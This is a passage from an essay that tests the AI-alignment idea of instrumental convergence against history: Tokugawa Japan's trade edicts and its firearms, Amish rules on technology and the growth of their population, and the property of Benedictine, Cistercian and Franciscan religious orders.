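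Historians disagree about what happened to the word next. According to *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*, officials soon adopted it as a name for what they called a sacred ancestral policy. But Ōshima (2006), in *Acceptance of "Sakoku-ron"*, traced the translation's readers and found that most had no part in making policy. The word spread, but people did not yet use it to describe Tokugawa Japan. Ōshima's account is probably right about the word, since it rests on closer study of the manuscripts.

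Officials came to treat the restrictions as ancestral law. In 1805 the shogunate told a Russian envoy that relations with any new country would violate the laws of its founders, according to *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* (2018). The founders had issued only a series of orders about particular dangers, and their successors turned these into a general principle when new foreigners began to arrive.

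Toby's correction can be taken too far. Vaporis agrees that "closed country" is misleading, but he accepts that the edicts restricted contact with foreigners until the 1850s and that people gradually came to see isolation as ideal. Diplomacy continued, but for more than two centuries Japanese sailors could not lawfully go to Manila and return home.

### Keeping trade from the lords

Ieyasu won at Sekigahara but let many of his surviving rivals keep their lands. The shoguns confiscated other enemies' domains and controlled about a quarter of Japan's arable land, according to Shippensburg University's *Tokugawa Political System*. That made them far stronger than any single lord, but several lords acting together could still threaten them. Some of the most dangerous former enemies, including the lords of Satsuma, were in the southwest, where they could profit from trade with the Asian mainland.

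Foreign trade could bring such a lord money, guns and allies. Vaporis thinks the shogunate wanted to stop hostile lords from buying European arms. *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* argues more broadly that the shogunate wanted the profits, technology, intelligence and alliances from abroad to serve its own rule. Its fear of Christian allies had some basis. Missionaries had converted lords and relied on them to press their followers to convert, and in the 1580s the Portuguese had fortified and controlled Nagasaki until Hideyoshi seized it.

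Other Tokugawa policies had the same purpose. From 1605 the shogunate banned the building of ships large enough to cross the ocean. It made lords spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The travel and extra households used up money that might have paid for an army. Guards on the main roads looked for guns coming into Edo and for hostages trying to leave.

None of these historians was writing about instrumental convergence, but their explanation makes the edicts weaker evidence of restraint. A ruler who wants to stay in power needs to be stronger than his rivals, so his share of the country's resources can matter more to him than the total. If trade would make the shogun 10% richer and the lord of Satsuma 50% richer, the shogun may be safer without it. An observer in 1630 could have correctly predicted that the shogunate would seek power and still wrongly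 expected it to build a larger merchant fleet. On this reading, the edicts fit the pursuit claim if the claim is about power, even though Japan as a whole gave up resources.

This explanation does not account for everything the shogunate gave up. The shogunate could have banned only the lords' ships and sent out its own, but it left the profits of shipping to the Dutch and Chinese. *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* suggests that officials feared Japanese travellers might provoke the Manchus, and that people lost interest in going abroad as the economy grew at home. The loss of interest may help to explain why travel did not revive, but it can't explain the ban, because most of the growth came later and a government does not need the death penalty to stop people from doing what they don't want to do. Giving up an official merchant fleet is the part of the policy that looks most like restraint,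 but the shogunate did so out of fear rather than because it had enough.

The shogunate also never fully controlled foreign relations. Howell (2024), in *Foreign Relations and Coastal Defense under the Mature Tokugawa Regime*, argues that the shogunate, though Japan's central authority, could not act alone in trade, diplomacy and coastal defence. Tsushima's lord, for instance, carried on a substantial illegal trade with Korea and took care to hide it.

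### Ryukyu and Ezo

Satsuma invaded Ryukyu in 1609, a generation before the edicts, and controlled the islands throughout the closed period. The king remained on his throne but paid Satsuma yearly tribute. He also continued to send tribute to China, and Satsuma secretly directed the trade that came with it for its own profit. Ryukyuan officials hid their subjection to Japan from the Chinese court. Chinese envoys knew but said little, since they also had reasons to keep the relationship going.

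Ryukyu was valuable to Satsuma mainly for its access to China, which the islands might have lost if Satsuma had annexed them openly. A lord who cared only about profit might therefore have left the king in place, so the kingdom's partial independence is not good evidence of restraint.

Japan had conquered Ryukyu before the edicts, but it expanded into Ezo after them. At first the lord of Matsumae mostly traded with the Ainu for fish, furs and other goods. In 1669 the Ainu leader Shakushain led a war against the Japanese and lost. Over the next century Matsumae leased stretches of the coast to merchants, who set up fisheries and put the Ainu to work in them, often by force. Much of the herring became fertilizer for farms further south. According to Arano, the shogunate regarded Ezo as a land with no sovereign, whose people lived under its protection.

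After Russian ships began to appear, the shogunate itself took direct control of eastern Ezo in 1799 and the rest in 1807. It gave the territory back to Matsumae in 1821 and took most of it again in 1855. Scholars who read Dutch books disagreed about how to respond to Russia. As Christiaens describes, Kudō Heisuke and Honda Toshiaki wanted to trade with Russia and explore the frontier, while others, including Shizuki, wanted stricter isolation and stronger coastal defences.

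Ezo is evidence for the claim that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources. The land was close, its fish were valuable, and no powerful state competed for it until the Russians came. In those conditions, Japanese merchants and officials kept expanding there through most of the period that later writers called closed.

### Farms, families and forests

Japan's largest gains in the seventeenth century came at home. Historians' estimates of its population in 1600 range from about 12 million to 17 million. The shogunate's first national count, in 1721, found about 26 million commoners, which suggests a total of roughly 30 million with samurai and other uncounted people. By most estimates, farmland grew by at least two-fifths over the same period, as villagers drained marshes, built dikes and cleared hillsides.

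Farmers also began to replace imports. Japan had bought large amounts of silk, cotton cloth, cane sugar and ginseng from abroad, but in the eighteenth century it increasingly produced its own. The decline in trade was therefore partly a change in how Japan obtained these goods, which fits Omohundro's second drive, to use existing resources better.

Population growth then slowed, and the official counts of commoners stayed between about 25 million and 27 million from 1721 to 1846. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s killed many people, and the northeast lost population while parts of the southwest gained it. Families also limited their size by marrying late, spacing births widely, and sometimes killing newborn babies. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to poverty and how much to planning, for instance to avoid dividing a small farm among several sons. Parents who planned ahead chose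 to limit their families, but many did so to keep their land.

The forests reached their limits sooner. After 1600 lords built castles and whole cities out of wood, and most of Edo had to be rebuilt after a fire in 1657. In *The Green Archipelago* (1989), the historian Conrad Totman described how loggers stripped the accessible old forests during the seventeenth century, and how rulers and villagers slowly learned to manage what was left. In 1666 the shogunate warned that soil from cleared slopes was washing into the rivers and ordered people to plant seedlings. Lords closed woodlands, posted guards and restricted who could use the best timber. In the Kiso valley of central Japan, a man could be beheaded for cutting down a protected cypress. During the eighteenth century villagers increasingly planted trees as a crop.

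These controls limited how much of a resource people used, but they do not show that anyone wanted less of it. A lord who wants timber for his grandson's castle has good reason to punish people who cut it now. The flat population and the forest laws are mainly evidence that Japan had reached the limits of its land and techniques. A society at those limits is a poor test of the unlimited claim because it could not easily have gathered more.

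### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, gave an account of Japanese firearms that would count much more heavily against the pursuit claim. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), he argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and went back to the sword. Japanese smiths had begun copying Portuguese matchlocks within two years of the guns' arrival in 1543, and by the 1590s about 30 per cent of the troops Hideyoshi sent to Korea used firearms. If Perrin was right, a capable society chose to give up a powerful weapon it knew how to make.

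*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) suggests that the story of Tokugawa Japan giving up guns appealed to readers in the 1970s who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Writers on both sides of the American gun debate later repeated it, and some added that samurai had considered firearms dishonourable. Japanese historians have criticized the story since the 1980s because the archives contradict it.

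Guns were common in the countryside. The lord of Kumamoto, in Kyushu, counted 1,630 in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number was rising when Perrin thought the Japanese were giving them up. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the revolt of 1637, a lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in Amakusa, but his successor returned them in 1639.

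The historian David Howell reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 article on the "social life" of firearms. He found that for most of the period villagers treated guns as farm tools, used to frighten or kill the deer and boar that ate their crops. They began to treat guns as weapons again in the 1840s, when they grew afraid of bandits and masterless samurai. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in Japan during the period. The estimate is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure may have been higher.

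Governments controlled these guns but did not try to get rid of them. Hideyoshi's 1588 order to disarm farmers listed firearms, but the officials who carried it out mostly took blades. In Kaga province they recorded 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. From 1657 the shogunate limited guns around Edo to hunting and protecting crops, and in the 1680s it extended controls to the rest of the country. Farmers usually borrowed guns that formally belonged to their lord, and the village kept track of who had them. In one village, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted more.

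People did hold back from shooting one another. When villagers protested against taxes, they sometimes brought guns but fired them only as signals, and lords generally did not use guns against them. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement that each side had reason to keep. Villagers wanted lower taxes and seldom hoped to overthrow their lord, while a lord who shot at his farmers risked losing his legitimacy. Harsh punishments also helped. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose people used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. This is a better example of restraint than the one Perrin described, because people had weapons and a reason to use them. But the restraint depended on threats and on what each side expected of the other, and neither side had lost interest in power.

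Production figures from Sakai, one of the main centres of gunmaking, support part of Perrin's case. Smiths there made 3,883 guns in 1653, but at most a few hundred a year by about 1700. Sales required the shogunate's approval, and many gunsmiths went into debt or changed trades. Galindo García also reports a decline at Nagahama, another centre, but his figures show yearly output rising from about 8 guns (387 from 1625 to 1673) to about 32 (284 from 1706 to 1714). Local smiths also took over some of the trade, and others made guns illegally, so production probably fell faster at the official centres than in the country as a whole.

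Perrin was also right that gun design barely advanced. The Japanese knew by 1643 about flintlocks, which did not need a burning cord to fire, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they never replaced the matchlock with it. Peace explains this better than contempt for guns does. No lord was preparing for a war in which he would need a faster gun, and matchlocks were good enough for scaring boars. This fits Omohundro's point that competition acts only on weaknesses a rival is currently exploiting. Contempt does not explain it, because samurai wrote more than two hundred scrolls on marksmanship and the shoguns included a volley of gunfire in their New Year ceremonies.

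Interest in better weapons returned with the threat of war. Russian raids, Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War and the arrival of American warships led Japanese scholars and officials to study Western arms and try to make their own. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country by itself, so after two centuries of trying to keep the lords weak, it had to let them buy and build modern weapons.

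## What do the Amish refuse, and what do they accumulate?

Ming officials and Tokugawa shoguns gave up foreign ventures largely to keep money and power away from rivals at home. The Amish, by contrast, refuse things that would save them labour or make them richer because they worry about how their own community might change. They are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose their religion. Their name comes from Jakob Ammann, who broke with other Swiss Anabaptists in 1693 over shunning wayward members. Many emigrated to North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to escape persecution, and the last congregation in Europe disbanded in 1937.

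The Amish became cautious about machines long after their church was founded. *Makers and Markers of Distinction* (2014) reports that until the late nineteenth century, Amish farmers used the same tools as their neighbours and were often ahead of them. In *Religious Culture and Economic Performance*, Coşgel found from census records that the Amish did not resist new technology between 1850 and 1880, although they invested in distinctive ways to preserve their religious culture.

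The Amish still use a good deal of technology. Michigan Public (2013) describes an Amish man in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who checks his voicemail about four times a day and has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and a refrigerated milk tank. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist and co-author of *The Amish* (2013), a standard account of the group, says the Amish "don't buy" many Americans' assumption that newer technology is better.

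### How a district decides

An Amish district is a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households. It worships in members' homes and barns, and splits when it outgrows them. Its rules, called the *Ordnung* (German for "order"), are mostly unwritten. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains that the Old Order Amish, the main branch, forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, to take electricity from public lines, or to attend high school. People promise to obey the Ordnung at baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties.

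Twice a year, before communion, members meet to review and affirm the rules. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, according to the historian Steven Nolt in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015). The bishop cannot decide for the district, but he controls the agenda, so he can put off a formal vote or ignore a new practice as it spreads. The economist Choy (2016), in *Religion and the Family*, adds that the members must agree unanimously. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* reports that the economist David Friedman thinks most people follow the bishop, although a member who dislikes one bishop's rules can move to another district.

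Most of the deciding happens between these meetings. A few members start using a device that no rule clearly covers, while others watch what happens and ask how neighbouring districts are handling it. Nolt writes that the burden of proof is always on change, but vague rules leave room to experiment. A district may reaffirm its ban on telephones in the home, for example, without settling how far from the house a shared telephone must stand. After months or years, the practice may become normal, or the district may ask people to give it up. A member who keeps breaking the rules and shows no remorse may face shunning, in which other members refuse, among other things, to eat with him or accept gifts from him.

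The Amish judge a device mainly by its effect on family and community. According to Nolt, they worry most that technology will make individuals self-reliant, so they often let members use something but not own it. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but may not install them at home. The rules are also looser farther from children. Most schools have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump, homes have somewhat more, and a builder working far from home may use a wide range of power tools. Many workshops run their machines on compressed air from a diesel engine, though a minister quoted by Peaceful Societies said nobody Amish had yet worked out how to run a television that way.

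### Telephones

Amish families in Lancaster County installed telephones in their homes in the early 1900s. Gossip on the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their telephones together. The church had concluded that a telephone conversation loses too much, since neither person can see the other's face, dress or posture. But telephones were useful, so groups of households put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved their telephones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner will be beside an outdoor phone.

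Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that did not yet have telephone lines. Nolt thinks most communities might have accepted mobile phones if the phones had only made calls. Once the phones could send texts and connect to the internet, many Amish people grew alarmed, because a person could now watch television, view pornography and have private conversations on a device that fit in a pocket.

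Lindsay Ems, who studied the Amish for three years, describes a "black-box phone" in *How the Amish Let Technology In Without Letting It Take Over*. Members of one settlement developed it because about 100 building crews left each day and needed to make calls. It is a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. Its makers deliberately left it too bulky to carry around.

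Ems repeatedly met Amish people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it, including a minister with a Facebook account. She interprets this as freedom to adapt, not as a search for loopholes. That may be true of the roughly 30 leaders and business owners she interviewed, but their behavior would look much the same if the rule were failing. Either way, the Amish need rules and penalties to limit what they acquire, and some break the rules anyway, as one would expect if people have a standing tendency to acquire useful things.

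### Cars and tractors

All Amish districts that use horses and buggies forbid members to drive cars, but most let them hire a non-Amish driver. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* attributes the ban to a fear that cars would pull the community apart, whereas a horse keeps people close to their neighbours. A hired driver costs money and needs notice, so people travel by car only when they have a good reason. Nolt quotes an Amish book of questions and answers that grants that the car is "hardly wrong in itself" but warns that using it freely "will certainly lead us where we don't want to go".

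Rules on tractors vary more. Choy reports that some districts allow all tractors, some forbid them, and others allow them only with steel wheels, which keep them off the roads. A farmer can plough with a steel-wheeled tractor but can't drive it to town. Some districts let him keep a tractor at the barn to power other machinery but make him use horses in the field. The horses slow him down, and at least one bishop approved of this, telling Nolt, "When the horse gets tired, you have to stop."

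### When gaining resources changes the goal

Omohundro assumes that an agent will want the same things after it gains resources. A faster processor doesn't change a chess robot's goal of winning. But a church's goals last only if its members' children adopt them, and a new resource can change what those children want. The Amish fear what alignment theorists call value drift, an unwanted change in an agent's or group's final goals over time.

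Suppose owning cars would make a district 20 per cent better at everything it values but would reduce the share of children who join the church from 85 to 60 per cent. If the district cares about how well its way of life will do in the next generation, it can multiply the share who join by how well they do. Without cars the result is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, and with cars it is 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72. The district should refuse the cars even though they would make it richer. They would be worth having only if they made it more than about 42 per cent better off.

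Bostrom's five convergent values include keeping one's final goals and gathering resources, and the Amish have to trade one against the other. Their refusal of cars is therefore an exception to the claim that agents with nearly any goal will pursue resources, but it follows from the same kind of instrumental reasoning that leads other agents to acquire cars.

The 20 per cent is invented, but the two shares are close to those of real groups. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives figures for three affiliations, or groups of districts with similar rules, in Ohio in 2005. The very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent of their children, the Old Order 86 per cent, and the New Order, which allows the most technology, 60 per cent.

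Technology may not be the cause, however. The Andy Weaver Amish shun anyone who leaves, while the New Order do not shun people who join another Bible-believing church. Choy compared these affiliations in Holmes County, Ohio, and attributes the difference to shunning. But the group that is strictest about machines is also strictest about shunning, so comparing three affiliations can't separate the two causes. Evidence on work is also mixed. Greksa (2002) found that when men in the Amish settlement of Geauga, Ohio, moved from farming to wage labour, their children did not become more likely to leave. In Lancaster, the same change did bring more departures. The Amish may be right that convenience would change their children, but nobody has measured how much each device contributes.

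Choy also doubts that the rules exist to protect a faith. In his model, they help parents get time and care from their grown children. The church's limits on schooling and technology reduce what the children can earn, so they spend less time working for wages and more with their parents. Parents can keep them in the church by threatening to disinherit them, and the congregation makes the threat credible. As the model predicts, children of richer parents left less often. If a family's buildings were worth twice as much, a child was 5 percentage points less likely to leave, compared with an average chance of about 15 per cent.

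Another explanation is that a good farm or shop is worth more to a child who stays among Amish relatives and customers. Choy dismisses this because the rules make the Amish less productive. But he also finds that they are about as wealthy as other people in Ohio, which makes the explanation harder to rule out.

Choy's better evidence is a comparison with the Hutterites, another Anabaptist people with similar beliefs, who own their property in common. They drive cars and use computerized farm machinery, but they put children in a communal kindergarten from the age of two and seat families apart at meals. Choy concludes that each group restricts whatever would draw effort away from where its economy needs it. But Nolt says the Amish fear members becoming independent of one another, and a Hutterite truck doesn't have that effect because it belongs to the whole colony. The comparison therefore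 fits both accounts, and in both the Amish refuse technology for the sake of something else.

Kraybill and Nolt, whom Choy quotes, explain that Amish churches also discourage large firms because the owner's work would crowd out his family. One Amish manufacturer of storage barns told them that if a business gets too big, "pretty soon you're living for your job". Ifft (2019) finds a similar limit in farming, where Amish families aim to produce enough to live on instead of expanding to become richer.

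### More people, farms and businesses

Limiting each farm does not limit the number of farms. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies Anabaptist groups, estimates the Amish population each year. Its *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the population at 421,200 in June 2026, about 10,200 more than a year before. In that year the Amish founded 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved. They now live in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces.

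Nearly all of this growth comes from births. In Yu's *Q&A* (2026), the Penn State researcher Cory Anderson says that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 per cent of people born Amish remain Amish. He and his colleagues found only 154 outsiders who had joined over the past 70 or 80 years. *Amish fertility in the United States*, by Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, supports the birth figure, finding just over six children per woman in both church records and a government survey.

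The Young Center says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. This matches the figures compiled by Kraybill and his co-authors, which rise from 6,300 people in 1901 to 273,710 in 2012. If the rate held, the population would grow from 421,200 in 2026 to 842,400 in 2046, about 13.5 million in 2126 and 431 million in 2226, well above the present population of the United States.

Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference to the projected Amish population. The Young Center's totals for 2017 and 2026 imply growth of 3.2 per cent a year, which doubles the population every 22 years and would give 9.4 million people in 2126. Growth in the most recent year was only 2.5 per cent, which would give 4.9 million, but a single year's estimate is not reliable evidence of a slowdown.

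Growth at this rate cannot last indefinitely, because land would run out. Anderson's records cover about 263,000 people in 50,000 households, or roughly five per household. At that size, 431 million people would form about 82 million households. If only half of them worked a small farm of 50 acres, they would need about two billion acres, more than all the land in the 48 contiguous states. Long before then, the Amish would have to marry later, have fewer children, see more of their children leave the Amish, or find work other than farming.

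Rising land prices have pushed many Amish men into carpentry, construction, shops and factories, and about half of the fathers in Choy's sample were farmers in 1988. In most societies families shrink as people leave farming, but Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that families there have stayed large. Families who want land also move to where it is cheaper. The Young Center lists fertile farmland at reasonable prices first among the reasons for starting a settlement. One settlement, at La Jara, Colorado, began in 2024 and already has about 210 people, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* (2026).

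The Amish also own many successful businesses. The Christian Century reports that only 10 per cent of Amish firms have failed, compared with 50 per cent of small businesses within five years. It gives no period for the Amish figure, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Amish firms have won contracts with companies such as Kmart and Ralph Lauren, and Kraybill says that "Amish millionaire" is no longer a contradiction in terms.

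Choy found that the median Amish household in Holmes County owned buildings worth $60,729 in 1988, while the median home in Ohio was worth $60,957. The Amish figure can include barns and ignores mortgages, so it may overstate their wealth, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they gave up wealth altogether. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports that average household income in the county for 27-year-olds from poorer homes rose by 24 per cent between 2005 and 2019, the largest relative gain of any American county. That figure includes people who are not Amish.

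This wealth is unevenly spread. Choy found wide differences between Amish households and no sign of much more redistribution than in the rest of American society, although each district keeps a fund for poorer members and richer members may have to lend to them without interest. *Amish Economic Transformations* (Moledina, McConnell and colleagues, 2014) used land records and church directories to study one heavily Amish part of Holmes County. It found economic differences within the community and raised the question of growing inequality. Land holdings varied with a family's affiliation and with whether it included a church leader.

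The Amish as a whole are therefore a poor counterexample to the pursuit claim, because they keep acquiring land, businesses and members. Their growth is not a plan to gain power, since they have no headquarters to make one and couples presumably have children because they want them. Refusing technology may help them grow. At 2005 rates, about 6.8 of an Andy Weaver couple's seven children would stay in the church, compared with 4.2 for a New Order couple with seven. In a study of 37,000 Amish households described in Religion Watch, Matthew Conrad found that some of the strictest groups also have the most children. Over several generations, the groups that give up the most should become a larger share of the Amish. One might expect the opposite from the selection claim, that competition removes or absorbs groups that do not expand.

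### Living inside a larger state

The Amish do not have to defend any of this themselves. The Ordnung forbids them to join the military, so other people fight for the country. They travel on public roads and sell to customers who drive cars and use the internet. Economists at Ball State University point out that the Amish pay most taxes, including income, sales and property taxes, and receive courts, police and national defence in return.

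They also need the state's permission to live as they do. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but Amish parents took theirs out after eighth grade, at about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger saw no evidence that Amish children would suffer from missing high school, according to *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, an encyclopedia entry. He added that the Amish would have lost if they had merely disliked the majority's values. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case much closer, because many Amish children later leave and have to make their own way.

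High school would raise Amish children's future wages, but it would also threaten the Amish way of life by placing them among teenagers with other ambitions. The ruling let Amish parents protect their way of life at the cost of some of this income. A stricter school law could have forced them to choose between obeying it and leaving the country, as persecution in Europe had forced their ancestors to.

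Their growth may put such permissions at risk. The Amish are exempt from Social Security, the federal pension system, and from its taxes on the self-employed, because they look after their own old people. Aaron Renn, a writer quoted in Religion Watch, warns that a tolerated minority should avoid becoming "too big or too visible". He thinks the Amish are now both and expects other Americans to look at their exemptions more sceptically.

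## Did monks and friars who gave up property stay poor?

Unlike the Amish, who own farms and shops but limit how they use them, Christian monks vowed to own nothing. Some religious orders valued poverty for its own sake. If such an order stayed poor, it would be an exception even to the incentive claim, since wealth would defeat its purpose.

Benedict of Nursia wrote his rule in the sixth century, and most Western monks came to follow it. It forbids a monk to call anything his own, "whether book or tablets or pen", as Ginex (2018) quotes it in the notes to *The Consuetudines of Guigo I, 5th Prior of the Carthusian Order*. But Benedict wanted the monastery to have its own water, mill and garden, if possible, so that monks would not need to go outside. The monastery is a separate agent from the monk, and because Benedict did not ask it to be poor, it could grow rich while every monk in it kept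 his vow.

Cluny, a Benedictine abbey in Burgundy, held villages, serfs and the right to collect tolls. In the letters in Fordham University's *Peter the Venerable vs. St. Bernard of Clairvaux*, Bernard, the best-known monk of the age, complains that Cluny holds its property just as laymen do. Peter, Cluny's abbot, answers that monks treat their peasants better than lords do. In Fordham University's *Regulations of the Property of Cluny, 1150*, Peter recalls that when he became abbot, Cluny had at least 300 monks but could not support 100 from its own income.

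### How the Cistercians grew rich

Bernard belonged to the Cistercians, who had set out to avoid all this. The order began in 1098, when a group of monks left a Benedictine abbey for Cîteaux, also in Burgundy, to follow Benedict's rule to the letter. According to *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015), the early statutes required them to live by their own labour, from crops and flocks. They could not own parish churches, mills, ovens or dependent peasants, or collect tithes (the tenth of the harvest that farmers owed to the Church). These were the usual sources of a monastery's income.

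The monks' strictness attracted gifts. Landowners who feared for their souls wanted the prayers of holy men, and the Cistercians would accept land that others had little use for. At first, a third of their English houses lay in or near the royal forests, where laws to protect the king's hunting made farming difficult. The monks turned much of this land into compact farms called granges, while most villagers worked scattered strips.

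The monks did not do all the work themselves. Each abbey took in lay brothers, mostly illiterate peasants who vowed chastity and obedience but spent more time in the fields and less in church than the monks did. Hired workers became more important around 1200. Relying on lay brothers and hired workers greatly weakened the ban on living from other people's labour, although the abbeys did not at first collect rents as other landlords did.

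A Cistercian abbey also spent little on itself. Suppose its land and flocks yield 5 per cent of their value each year and the monks use 3 per cent. If they put the other 2 per cent into more land and animals, the estate doubles about every 35 years and is about seven times as large after a century. If a knight's family starts with the same estate and spends the whole yield on horses, dowries and a stone hall, its estate doesn't grow. The family may also have to divide its land among heirs, which an abbey never does.

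The popes also helped. In 1132 Innocent II excused the Cistercians from paying tithes on land they worked themselves. A tithe was a tenth of the harvest, but it could be a much larger share of the surplus. If a grange grew 100 sacks of grain and needed 60 for seed and food, the monks would have 30 sacks to sell after paying the tithe and 40 without it, a third more. Other clergy complained about their lost income, and in 1215 a council of the Western Church made the Cistercians pay tithes on most land they acquired from then on.

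By about 1300, Fountains Abbey in Yorkshire could offer Italian merchants about 76 sacks of wool a year, which would have required the fleeces of perhaps 15,000 sheep. Some abbeys removed whole villages to make room for outlying farms called granges. The Cistercian order's general chapter, the yearly meeting of its abbots, forbade abbeys to buy more land around 1190, but the ban failed.

The Cistercians fit the pursuit claim partly for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give, since abbots found land useful for feeding more monks and building larger churches. But the monks also valued work and plain living for their own sake, which together produced a surplus every year whether or not anyone wanted one.

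### Weber on self-denial and wealth

The German sociologist Max Weber made this mechanism famous in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). People produce more by working hard, and a strict conscience stops them from consuming the extra, so they save and invest it. Weber was mainly explaining why capitalism grew among Protestants, but he thought they had carried this discipline out of the monastery and into ordinary working life. He described monastic asceticism as a "systematically developed method of rational life conduct" (in the translation that Andersen and colleagues use).

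Weber also thought that the wealth tended to destroy the discipline that had produced it. Monks who could afford better food and more servants grew lax, and reformers then left to found a stricter house, which also grew rich. The Amish refuse cars because they fear a similar change in their children. The Cistercians refused comforts but kept the profits, which exposed them to the same danger.

Andersen and colleagues tested whether Cistercian habits had spread to the people around the abbeys. They compared 40 English counties, leaving out London and Middlesex, and used population growth between 1377 and 1801 as a measure of rising productivity. This is reasonable for a period when better harvests mostly led to more surviving children. They measured Cistercian influence mainly by the order's share of religious houses in each county, and controlled for factors such as soil quality, coal and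 Roman roads.

A county where the Cistercian share was 10 percentage points higher had about 16 to 22 per cent more growth in population density over the period. The Benedictines, who were far more numerous, had no such effect. The Cistercians might have picked promising places, so the economists also used the location of royal forests in the thirteenth century to predict where the order would settle. By this method, having at least one Cistercian house added about a tenth of a percentage point to a county's yearly growth, compared with an average growth rate of 0.16 per cent. Over four centuries, that would leave a county with about 65 per cent more people than it would otherwise have had.

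The difference is much smaller in the raw averages. Population density doubled in counties with a Cistercian house, from 32 people per square kilometre in 1377 to 64 in 1801, and grew by about 83 per cent in the eight counties without one, from 29 to 53. Most of the estimated effect therefore depends on the controls and on the assumption that royal forests affected later growth only through the monks. The gap also opened after 1600, when the abbeys had been gone for two generations. The economists take this as a sign that values spread slowly from parents to children, but something else about those counties could also explain it.

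In the model, people who work 20 per cent harder can afford proportionately more children, who inherit the habit. If 1 per cent of a population starts out working this hard, about half will do so after 25 generations, or some 500 years. Nobody in the model tries to expand. This resembles the growth of the strictest Amish groups, except that monks had no children and would have had to pass the habit on to their neighbours.

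The study is better evidence about the monks' neighbours than about the monks. Its results fit Weber's idea that teaching people to work hard makes them richer, but it did not measure the wealth of any abbey. The economists also looked for Cistercian values in a modern survey of 32,358 Europeans. People who grew up where the order had once been strong were more likely to think children should learn to work hard, but the link with thrift was far weaker. Weber's mechanism needs both, because people who work hard accumulate wealth only if they save some of what they earn.

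### Friars who used things without owning them

Francis of Assisi, who founded the Franciscans in 1209, tried to extend Benedict's ban on personal property to the order itself. His rule of 1223 forbade the friars to own a house, a place or anything else, individually or as an order. They could not accept coins, even through another person. They were to work or beg for their food and preach to ordinary people, mostly in towns.

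The Franciscan order grew to some 1,400 houses by the early fourteenth century, and it needed churches for preaching and books for training preachers. In 1245 the pope agreed to own whatever donors gave to the friars, unless the donors kept ownership themselves. In 1279 a later pope, Nicholas III, declared that the friars had only "simple use" of their goods, with no legal right that they could defend in court. Bonagratia of Bergamo, a lawyer who had joined the order, compared the friars to a horse, which eats its oats without owning them.

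The arrangement, an attempt to prevent accumulation by law, lasted until Pope John XXII, a lawyer by training, dismantled it. According to the encyclopedia entry *John XXII, Pope*, he first moved against the Spirituals, the friars who wanted the strictest poverty. The inquisition received 25 of them and burned four. The wider order then met at Perugia in May 1322 and declared it sound doctrine that Christ and his apostles had owned nothing, "either severally or in common". John replied on 8 December with the decree *Ad conditorem canonum*, in which he refused to go on owning most of the friars' goods. Santo Sepulcro's *John XXII* recounts that he called it ridiculous to pretend that every scrap of food the friars ate belonged to the pope.

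John's legal argument was about things that people use up. A man can ride someone else's horse and give it back, but he can't give back cheese he has eaten, so whoever may lawfully eat the cheese must in effect own it. John repeated the point in a later decree, which is among the British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty*. He also made the practical argument that giving up legal title had not freed the friars from worldly cares, since they took as much trouble to get and keep things as other religious people did, and that the pope got nothing out of his ownership except lawsuits.

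In 1323 Pope John XXII made it heresy to say that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. The next year, in *Quia quorundam*, he declared those who attacked his rulings heretics and rebels whom everyone should avoid. Michael of Cesena, the head of the Franciscans, fled the papal court in 1328 with Bonagratia and the philosopher William of Ockham, but most friars stayed and obeyed.

John had his own reasons for the quarrel, since the claim that Christ had owned nothing was awkward for a Church that owned a great deal. But his practical argument identifies the main weakness of the arrangement. Resources help an agent because it can use them, and the friars could still use the property. A friary with a library could train preachers whoever held the title to the books. The bar on ownership also depended on the pope, and one pope could withdraw what another had granted. Above all, the friars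 had conflicting final goals. They wanted to be poor, but they also wanted to save souls, and buildings and books were very useful for that. In 1563 the Council of Trent allowed most orders of friars to own property in common, though it kept the ban for the strictest Franciscans.

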